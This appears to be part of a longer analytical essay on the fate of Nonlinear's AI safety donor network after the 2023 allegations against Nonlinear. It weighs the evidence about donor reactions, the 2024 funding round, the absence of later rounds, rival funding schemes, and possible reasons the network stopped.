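The donors' silence is hard to interpret. A fund that publishes its grants may have to explain why it stopped supporting someone, but a private donor can stop using a database without telling anyone. Donors who kept using it also had little reason to say so, since defending Nonlinear in public could draw criticism.

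SoonKhen, a former executive director of Rethink Charity, which had been Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor, explained how the sponsorship worked but did not assess how well Nonlinear had used the money. Rethink Charity accepted grants for Nonlinear, paid them out according to an agreement and a budget, and monitored progress through Nonlinear's reports. Grantable's *Nonlinear Inc*, a profile based on US tax filings, lists $780,575 in grants from Rethink Charity to Nonlinear in 2022 and 2023. Rethink Charity was presumably passing on other funders' money, so the sum doesn't measure its own confidence in Nonlinear. But someone outside Nonlinear was receiving reports on much of its funding, which is some reassurance about Pace's worry that it might spend grants on other things.

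Forum comments cannot establish how donors reacted. They show which objections were circulating and what some readers found persuasive, and donors who followed the forums could have read them. But the commenters were self-selected and included friends of the founders, former colleagues and long-standing critics. Nonlinear had also found many of its donors outside the forums. Those donors were deciding which projects to fund, so they could dislike how Nonlinear had treated its staff and still fund a good project from its database, as long as they checked the project themselves.

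### Nonlinear's account of the damage

Nonlinear said that its reputation had suffered badly, but that much of the harm came before Pace's September post. It blamed Alice and Chloe, saying they had spent a year and a half telling people in effective altruism false stories about it. Woods wrote that during that time people had "treated us like lepers" and withdrawn invitations to events. She also said that after the post, many people had contacted Nonlinear privately but were afraid to defend it in public.

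Nonlinear had a reason to stress the damage, since it was presenting itself as the victim of false accusations, but an organisation that depends on donors and applicants gains little by telling them that others avoid it. The Community Health team's conference restrictions support the claim about events, at least for 2023. Woods did not name a funder who had withdrawn or say how much money Nonlinear had lost. Some people still dealt with Nonlinear. It thanked nine people by name for feedback on the reply, including Spencer Greenberg and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, while noting that they did not necessarily endorse the reply.

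If Woods was right about the timing, Nonlinear already had a poor reputation when it launched the Network. Yet by Nonlinear's own count, the number of participating donors was growing at the time. Most of these donors either had not heard the stories about Nonlinear or joined despite them.

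## The Network's activity and visibility after September 2023

The controversy did not immediately end the Network. Nonlinear took applications for at least one more round, with a deadline in March 2024, three and a half months after it published its reply to the allegations. No round after 2024 is known. The controversy may have delayed the second round, made it smaller, or helped to prevent a third.

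### Plans made before the allegations

In the summer of 2023, Kat Woods was still promoting the Network and expected it to grow. Foresight Institute's newsletter *Working on AI Safety?* lists her talk about it among the August seminars and invites readers to an event in Berlin on 7 September, the day Ben Pace published his post. Woods's remark that the first round was successful shows that Nonlinear meant to carry on, but because she made it before the post, it can't show that donors stayed afterwards.

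Woods planned to add matching and quadratic funding. With matching, a sponsor adds to what other donors give, such as a dollar for every dollar. Quadratic funding divides a sponsor's pool so that the number of donors counts for more than the size of their gifts. The standard formula gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. If a hundred people each gave $1, the project would receive $10,000, including $9,900 from the pool. If one person gave $100, the pool would add nothing. Pools are limited, so organisers usually scale the payments down.

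Either plan would have required more trust in Nonlinear than the first round did. With a shared pool, somebody has to hold the money or at least work out who gets it. With quadratic funding, somebody must also check that nobody is donating through multiple accounts. Pace's warning about regranting would have applied to any pool that Nonlinear ran. Nonlinear is not known to have held a round of either kind.

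The summary of Foresight Institute's talk *Nonlinear Network Information Session* may credit the Network to Foresight because its writer confused the Network with the institute's own AI safety grants. Foresight launched those grants, its first grant programme, in August 2023, according to its *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023). It reported receiving more than 50 applications and approving two grants, worth about $122,700 in total, in the programme's first few months. Nonlinear is not known to have published comparable figures for the Network.

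Foresight wrote that update between mid-September and mid-October 2023, when the allegations were recent. Its seminar highlights include five of the seven items from the August newsletter, leaving out Woods's talk and an interview with the former poker player Liv Boeree. Lack of space is at least as good an explanation for omitting the talk as the possibility that Foresight may have begun distancing itself from Nonlinear, since the Boeree interview was also left out and Foresight has kept a page for the recording of Woods's talk on its website.

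### The 2024 round

*Funding opportunity for personal/professional development for those working in AI safety*, which atury and Billingsley (2024) posted on the EA Forum on 25 March 2024, is the only dated notice of the second round. They invited people in the field to apply to the Network by 29 March for money for coaching, therapy, tutors, classes, books, workshops or software. The post refers to Nonlinear as "they", so presumably neither author worked there.

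This offer is much narrower than the first round's, which covered whole research projects and budgets of up to several million dollars. But it may have been only part of the round. atury and Billingsley wrote that Nonlinear was "supportive" of people applying for development budgets, which sounds like encouragement to use a wider round for an extra purpose. The offer also resembles the Nonlinear Support Fund, a separate scheme of productivity grants for people in AI safety. In a comment on the EA Forum's list of funding opportunities, Nonlinear said the Support Fund covered books, classes and workshops. The Network may have taken over some of the fund's work.

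The post, published six months after Pace's, received 18 points and no comments, according to the EA Forum list of posts about Nonlinear. Few people seem to have noticed it, so the absence of comments about the allegations doesn't show that trust had been restored. The launch announcement had earned 66 points on LessWrong and prompted an argument about Nonlinear's reputation. The difference in scores is weak evidence about demand for the Network, because the founders wrote the launch announcement to introduce something new, while outsiders wrote the later post as a short reminder. An announcement of the 2024 round by Nonlinear itself would make a fairer comparison, but none is known.

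A second source confirms that the Network was active in 2024. AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for people in the field, lists the Network as closed on its page *Funding* (2026) and adds "Last round was in 2024". The page was last updated on 19 March 2026. The entry refers to a donor circle, so Nonlinear probably still had some donors in 2024. Nobody has said how many there were, whether they funded anything, or whether they were the same people as in 2023, so the entry doesn't rule out that most of the original donors had left.

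### Where a later round would have shown

AISafety.com's page is also the best evidence that there was no third round, at least up to March 2026. Its editors track about 60 funding schemes and give closing dates for some, and a funder looking for applicants has good reason to keep its entry current. The forums are less reliable. The EA Forum's list of posts about Nonlinear contains nothing on the Network after March 2024, but it lacks even the April 2023 launch announcement, so Nonlinear could have announced another round there without the post appearing on the list. A private round for applicants whom Nonlinear or its donors already knew might have left no public trace.

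A reader asked "Is this going to run again?" under the LessWrong launch post. The question is undated and has no reply. If it was posted before March 2024, Nonlinear missed an easy chance to tell an interested person about the second round. If it was posted later, the lack of a reply is consistent with the organisers having quietly dropped the scheme.

AI safety funders are often closed to applications. More than half of the schemes on AISafety.com's page were not accepting applications in March 2026, including some at well-established funders such as the Future of Life Institute. Some had stopped permanently or for a long time. Lightspeed Grants gave out $8 million in its 2023 round and has been inactive since. GiveWiki, which also offered a single place for AI safety funding applications, is no longer active. A scheme could therefore stop after two rounds without a scandal being the cause.

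The editors give no reason for the Network's closure and do not mention the allegations in its entry. They keep other defunct schemes on the page, so the Network's continued listing is not an endorsement. If they had removed it, only a stated policy or an explanation from them could have shown that distrust was the reason, since editors also leave out schemes that are inactive, that they think are too small, or that they have never heard of.

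### Nonlinear's money and other projects

There is no sign that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Nonlinear's largest known institutional funder, gave it another grant in the year and a half after its 2022 grant. In December 2023, an editor changed the date on Nonlinear's funding totals in the EA Forum wiki (2023) from July 2022 to that month but left the amounts the same, perhaps without checking for new grants. Even if the totals were right, Nonlinear may not have applied again. A rejected application from after September 2023, with the recommenders' reasons, would be far better evidence that the fund had lost confidence in Nonlinear than an unchanged total.

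Nonlinear's other work continued for some time. Its podcast, the Nonlinear Library, used text-to-speech software to turn forum posts into audio. It was still running in July 2024, when it released a reading of defun's *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (2024), a post about Open Philanthropy's grants. Nonlinear later closed the podcast because the forums had started producing their own audio, not because of the controversy.

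Woods was still running Nonlinear in July 2024, when she discussed slowing down AI development on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Topics included technologies that societies had slowed in the past, feasible regulations, and what an ordinary person could do. The host, Spencer Greenberg, had advised Nonlinear informally, so the invitation is poor evidence of how people outside her circle saw her. The subject is more informative, because it was very different from the Network's work of matching researchers with donors.

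Nonlinear also offered grants to people who raised awareness of the risks of AI or campaigned for a pause in its development. AISafety.com's page lists these grants as closed, along with Superlinear, Nonlinear's platform for AI safety project prizes. By March 2026, none of the three Nonlinear schemes on the page was taking applications. This makes it less likely that the Network ended for a reason specific to it. Nonlinear may have been giving up grantmaking in general, whether because of its reputation, a shortage of money or a change of plan.

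### Why the rounds were late and then stopped

Preparing the reply to Pace could plausibly explain the gap between the first two rounds. Their known deadlines were ten months apart, and Nonlinear spent three of those months on its long reply. It had a small staff, and the founders who had launched the Network were defending themselves. The second deadline came soon enough after the reply to fit this explanation. But Nonlinear had not publicly promised a date for the second round, so there may have been no delay. An internal schedule with a round tentatively planned for autumn 2023, or a message to donors postponing one, would settle the question. Nonlinear finished the reply in December 2023, so that work can hardly explain why there was no round in 2025.

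Nonlinear described the Network as an experiment from the beginning, and KatSpartz and colleagues said they would expand it to causes other than AI safety if it succeeded. The second round shows that Nonlinear did not always intend to stop after one, but the trial may still have disappointed its organisers. They are not known to have expanded it, even though Woods had called the first round successful. The number of applications and the amount donated in each round would show whether the Network was worth the effort. If both were already low in 2023, before the allegations, the case for blaming the controversy would be much weaker.

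Competition came too late to explain the gap in 2023, but it could have made a third round seem less necessary. Catalyze Impact, which helps people found AI safety organisations, described a similar service in *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*. It planned about two rounds a year, with one in early February 2025, and expected members to spend 2 to 10 hours on each. One circle was for donors giving $15,000 or more to non-profits, and another for investors with at least $20,000. Catalyze Impact later reported that several of the eleven organisations in its winter 2024/25 programme had received their first funding with members' help.

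That service did not replace the Network for everyone. Catalyze focused on new organisations doing technical work, whereas an individual researcher could apply to the Network for a few thousand dollars. That researcher might have turned to Manifund instead, where donors choose among publicly listed projects. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* also advertised a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai, a newer scheme with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and plans for a public repository. Public listings address one of the objections raised at the Network's launch, because applicants can see that their proposal is on display, but they give up the confidentiality of a closed database. Showing that donors moved to one of these schemes would require statements from donors saying that they did, and when.

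A change of focus fits the timing of the Network's end better. Within four months of the March 2024 deadline, Woods was publicly arguing for slowing AI down, and Nonlinear's advocacy grants were for the same cause. Someone who thinks there is little time left may well prefer campaigning to organising grant rounds for research. But the controversy could have caused the change, because a donor network in AI safety is hard to run without goodwill on the EA Forum, which campaigners don't need to reach the public. A plan from before September 2023 to move staff towards advocacy would suggest that the decision was independent of the controversy, while notes from 2024 mentioning difficulty in recruiting donors would suggest that it was not.

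Lost trust could explain both the gap and the ending, which makes it an attractive explanation but a hard one to test. If it was the cause, fewer donors would have joined in 2024 than in 2023, some of the original donors would have asked to leave after September, and applicants would have withdrawn or stayed away. Nonlinear would have most of the records needed to check this: its donor list before each round, the number of applications, and its correspondence with people who left. Donors could also say why they stopped using the database and whether they had planned to continue before reading Pace's post.
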